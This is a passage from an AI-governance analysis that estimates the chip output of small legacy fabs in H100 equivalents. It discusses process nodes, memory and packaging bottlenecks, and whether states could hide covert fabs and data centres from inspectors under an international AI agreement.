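Real six-inch wafers would give about a fifth fewer chips. Only about 12 whole H100s fit on each wafer, so four wafers hold 48 instead of 60. Nobody runs a 4 nm process on six-inch wafers, so these figures only express the plants' volume in modern terms.

Both numbers are tiny by commercial standards. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the combined computing power of the Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million H100s. A year of Fort Meade's output would provide less than 5% of that computing power.

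A state breaking an agreement would care more about the agreement's limits than about the market, because its rivals would be keeping to those limits. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set a strict limit on the number of operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues have the lowest, at 10²⁴. Another proposal sets 10²⁵, and two set 10²⁷. NVIDIA's preliminary figures give the H100 a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, one year's chips would reach the limits in these times:

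| Limit on a training run | 7,500 H100s (MESA's volume) | 90,000 H100s (Fort Meade's volume) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 4 days | 8 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 39 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 11 years | 11 months |

Under the lowest limit, even a fab with MESA's volume could make enough chips for a serious violation within its first year. Under the highest limit, that would take several years.

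### The same wafers on the real process

MESA made its chips at 350 nm. The Pentium II, Intel's leading PC processor of 1997, is a good guide to what that generation could do. *Pentium II Debuts at 300 MHz* (Gwennap, 1997) reports that it had 7.5 million transistors on 203 square millimetres. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, about 2,700 times as many per square millimetre.

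One H100 has as many transistors as about 10,700 Pentium IIs. That many Pentium IIs would cover 2.2 square metres, the area of about 120 six-inch wafers. MESA could therefore make the transistor equivalent of about eight H100s a year, and Fort Meade about 100.

Those are upper limits, because they assume that no silicon is wasted and every chip works. In practice, about 60 whole Pentium IIs fit on a six-inch wafer. If half of them work, matching one H100 takes about 360 wafers, and the yearly totals fall to about three for MESA and 34 for Fort Meade. At the 15% yield that Fort Meade reported for its large chips, MESA would need more than a year to match one H100.

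Even these figures are probably too high. Gwennap calls the Pentium II's process 0.28 micron, while *Pentium II Microprocessor* calls it 0.35. If Gwennap's figure is more accurate, a true 0.35-micron plant would fit about a third fewer transistors on each wafer. Fort Meade worked at 0.5 micron or coarser, which would roughly halve its total. MESA's radiation protections also take up space.

The old transistors are also slower. The Pentium II ran at up to 300 million cycles a second, while NVIDIA's performance figures imply nearly 1.8 billion for the H100. A machine with as many of the old transistors as an H100 has would therefore do about a sixth of the work per second, even if its designers arranged them equally well. It would probably do less, because passing data between its thousands of chips would slow it down.

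Power is a bigger problem. Gwennap estimated that the Pentium II processor alone would use up to 30 watts. At that rate 10,700 of them would draw 320 kilowatts, compared with about 700 watts for the fastest version of the H100. Allowing for the difference in speed, the old chips would use well over 2,000 times as much electricity for the same calculation.

### Which input matters most

Wccftech, a hardware news site, lists the size and transistor count of NVIDIA's data-centre chips back to 28 nm. The table uses those figures to estimate how many H100s' worth of transistors MESA could make in a year with different processes and yields. The estimates for Fort Meade would be 12 times as high.

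| Process | Chip used for comparison | Million transistors per mm² | 15% yield | 50% yield | 85% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | H100 | 98 | 2,250 | 7,500 | 12,750 |
| 7 nm | A100 | 66 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 8,500 |
| 16 nm | GP100 | 25 | 570 | 1,900 | 3,300 |
| 28 nm | GM200 | 13 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 350 nm | Pentium II | 0.04 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

These plants were irrelevant to AI much more because of their old process nodes than because of their small clean rooms. Moving from 350 nm to 4 nm multiplies the output by about 2,700, while moving from MESA's volume to Fort Meade's multiplies it by 12, and raising the yield from 15% to 85% multiplies it by less than six. Even with a clean room ten times as large, Sandia could have matched only about 28 H100s a year at 350 nm.

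Most of that gap, a factor of about 360, lies between 350 nm and 28 nm. Going from 28 nm to 4 nm adds only a factor of seven. A violator could therefore get a useful number of transistors from a process well behind the frontier, using machines that are much easier to buy.

However, transistor counts overstate the performance of chips made on older processes. The H100 has about 1.5 times as many transistors as its predecessor, the A100, but NVIDIA rated it 3.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Some of that gain came from better design, which a violator could copy, and some from the newer process. If its chips were only as fast as actual A100s, a 7 nm plant with MESA's volume would produce the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s a year, instead of the 5,000 estimated from transistor counts.

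The upgrades considered for the two plants would not have changed much. If density rises with the square of the reduction in feature size, Fort Meade's planned move to 0.22 micron would have let it match about 85 H100s a year. In 2016 Sandia was considering 90 nm technology and 300-mm wafers. With both upgrades and the same 1,000 wafers a year, it could have matched about 170.

### What a count of processors leaves out

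These figures all assume that the plant has the machines it needs. For 4 nm chips, these include EUV lithography machines, which only ASML sells. China has so far built only a prototype. A 7 nm plant can use older machines, as SMIC does, but they have to expose some layers several times. This adds processing time and chances for error, so a violator using them should expect one of the lower yields, towards the left of the table.

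An H100 also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. NVIDIA fits five 16-gigabyte stacks, for a total of 80 gigabytes. A stack of that capacity usually contains eight memory chips, so each H100 needs about 40. Epoch AI uses 11 by 11 mm as the standard footprint of a stack. At that size, the memory chips in one H100 have a combined area about six times that of its processor.

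A secret plant that had to make its own memory would use most of its wafers for that memory. The memory for 7,500 H100s would take about 600 wafers even if every memory chip worked, compared with 250 for the processors. If MESA's 250 wafers had to supply both, yearly output would fall to about 2,200 H100s. Memory also requires a different production process, so the state would in effect need a second fab.

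Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A state could try to divert some of their output, or use ordinary memory, which is widely sold. An AI chip with ordinary memory would work but spend much of its time waiting for data.

The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory stacks on a base of finely wired silicon. When it fails, the manufacturer loses both the processor and the memory. Epoch AI puts the yield for the H100's type of packaging at 95% to 99%, so a practised manufacturer would lose at most a few hundred of the 7,500 chips. A violator would mainly struggle to acquire the equipment and learn the technique.

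Processors have been the easiest of these parts to obtain in the commercial industry. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's output of advanced processors and similar chips. It also found that processors made up 13% to 14% of spending on AI chip components, while memory's share rose to 63%.

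SemiAnalysis expected that China's Huawei could make millions of AI chips in one year, but that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit its production the next. Inspectors who could not find a hidden fab might therefore still notice its owner trying to obtain memory.

### How hard a covert fab would be to build

Most researchers who have considered the question think a covert fab for advanced AI chips is infeasible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart write that building a chip supply chain in secret "appears very difficult", and that whistleblowers and international rules may be enough to expose an attempt. They think tracking key equipment such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert production for years.

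They have low confidence in most of their ratings of how feasible each method is, and those ratings assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also warn that a superintelligent AI might invent a way of making chips that bypasses the suppliers that inspectors watch.

Scher and colleagues likewise consider the supply chain hard to copy in secret, but they note that China already has part of one. China would only have to conceal some of what its existing supply chain produces. Scher and colleagues suggest that an agreement could ban all new AI chips if monitoring proved impossible. Inspectors would still have to find the fab, but they would not have to count its output, since any AI chip it made would be a violation.

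Koopmanschap and Barten expect that for some years frontier fabs will remain too large and complex to build covertly. The American plants support their point about complexity. MESA needs more than 150 sets of equipment to make four wafers a day, and a 4 nm fab would need more process steps and far more delicate machines.

The part about size is weaker. Commercial fabs are huge because they make huge numbers of chips, but a violator could do a lot with 3,000 wafers a year. The smallest possible fab, with a single machine of each kind, would still be a substantial building, but it could be much smaller than anything TSMC would consider worth building.

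The American plants provide little evidence about whether a state could keep such a building secret, since their owners did not try to hide them. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching the hundreds or thousands of people with the skills to design or make advanced chips, but the Shenzhen lithography laboratory recruited experts for years before the press found out about it.

Koopmanschap and Barten also expect covert fabs to become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls. It falls mainly because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, two years of progress would more than offset the difference in transistor density between 28 nm and 4 nm chips. The older chips' lower speed and higher power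 use would take longer to offset.

The precedents support the argument better here, because India, Britain and the United States all run small fabs with old technology. MESA's process is too old for its output to matter soon, but a 28 nm plant of the same size might become a concern within a few years. The parties to an agreement could respond by lowering its limits or by restricting research that makes training more efficient.

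### Where the chips would go

Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors would become unable to find hidden data centres sooner than hidden fabs, because a fab is larger and easier to spot than the data centre it supplies. They put the threshold for reliable satellite detection at 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. That figure is based on a single test of an image classifier, which found every site in the sample above that size and missed all the smaller ones.

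With a modern process, a plant of MESA's volume would take 16 months to fill a data centre of that size. A plant of Fort Meade's volume would fill nine in a year, but its owner would not need to build them that large. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, which uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. The 90,000 chips from a plant of Fort Meade's volume would be enough for 18 such clusters.

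The clusters could work together on one training run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical and argue that even a 30% increase in cost would not deter a state. The owner could also choose much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and that one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Inspectors would therefore have a better chance of stopping these chips at the fab than of finding them afterwards.

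In the early years of an agreement, however, a small covert fab would be a minor source of hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million existing AI chips might be unaccounted for when an agreement began, as many as a fab with Fort Meade's output would make in 11 years. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A state could hold back some of its existing chips at almost no cost. The fab would become more important as those chips wore out or became obsolete.

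A violator using 350 nm chips would be easier to catch. Matching one H100 would take about 63,000 chips like the Pentium II, drawing 1.9 megawatts. Satellites could reliably find a data centre of such chips once it had the computing power of about five H100s, less than a third of the 16 H100s at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.
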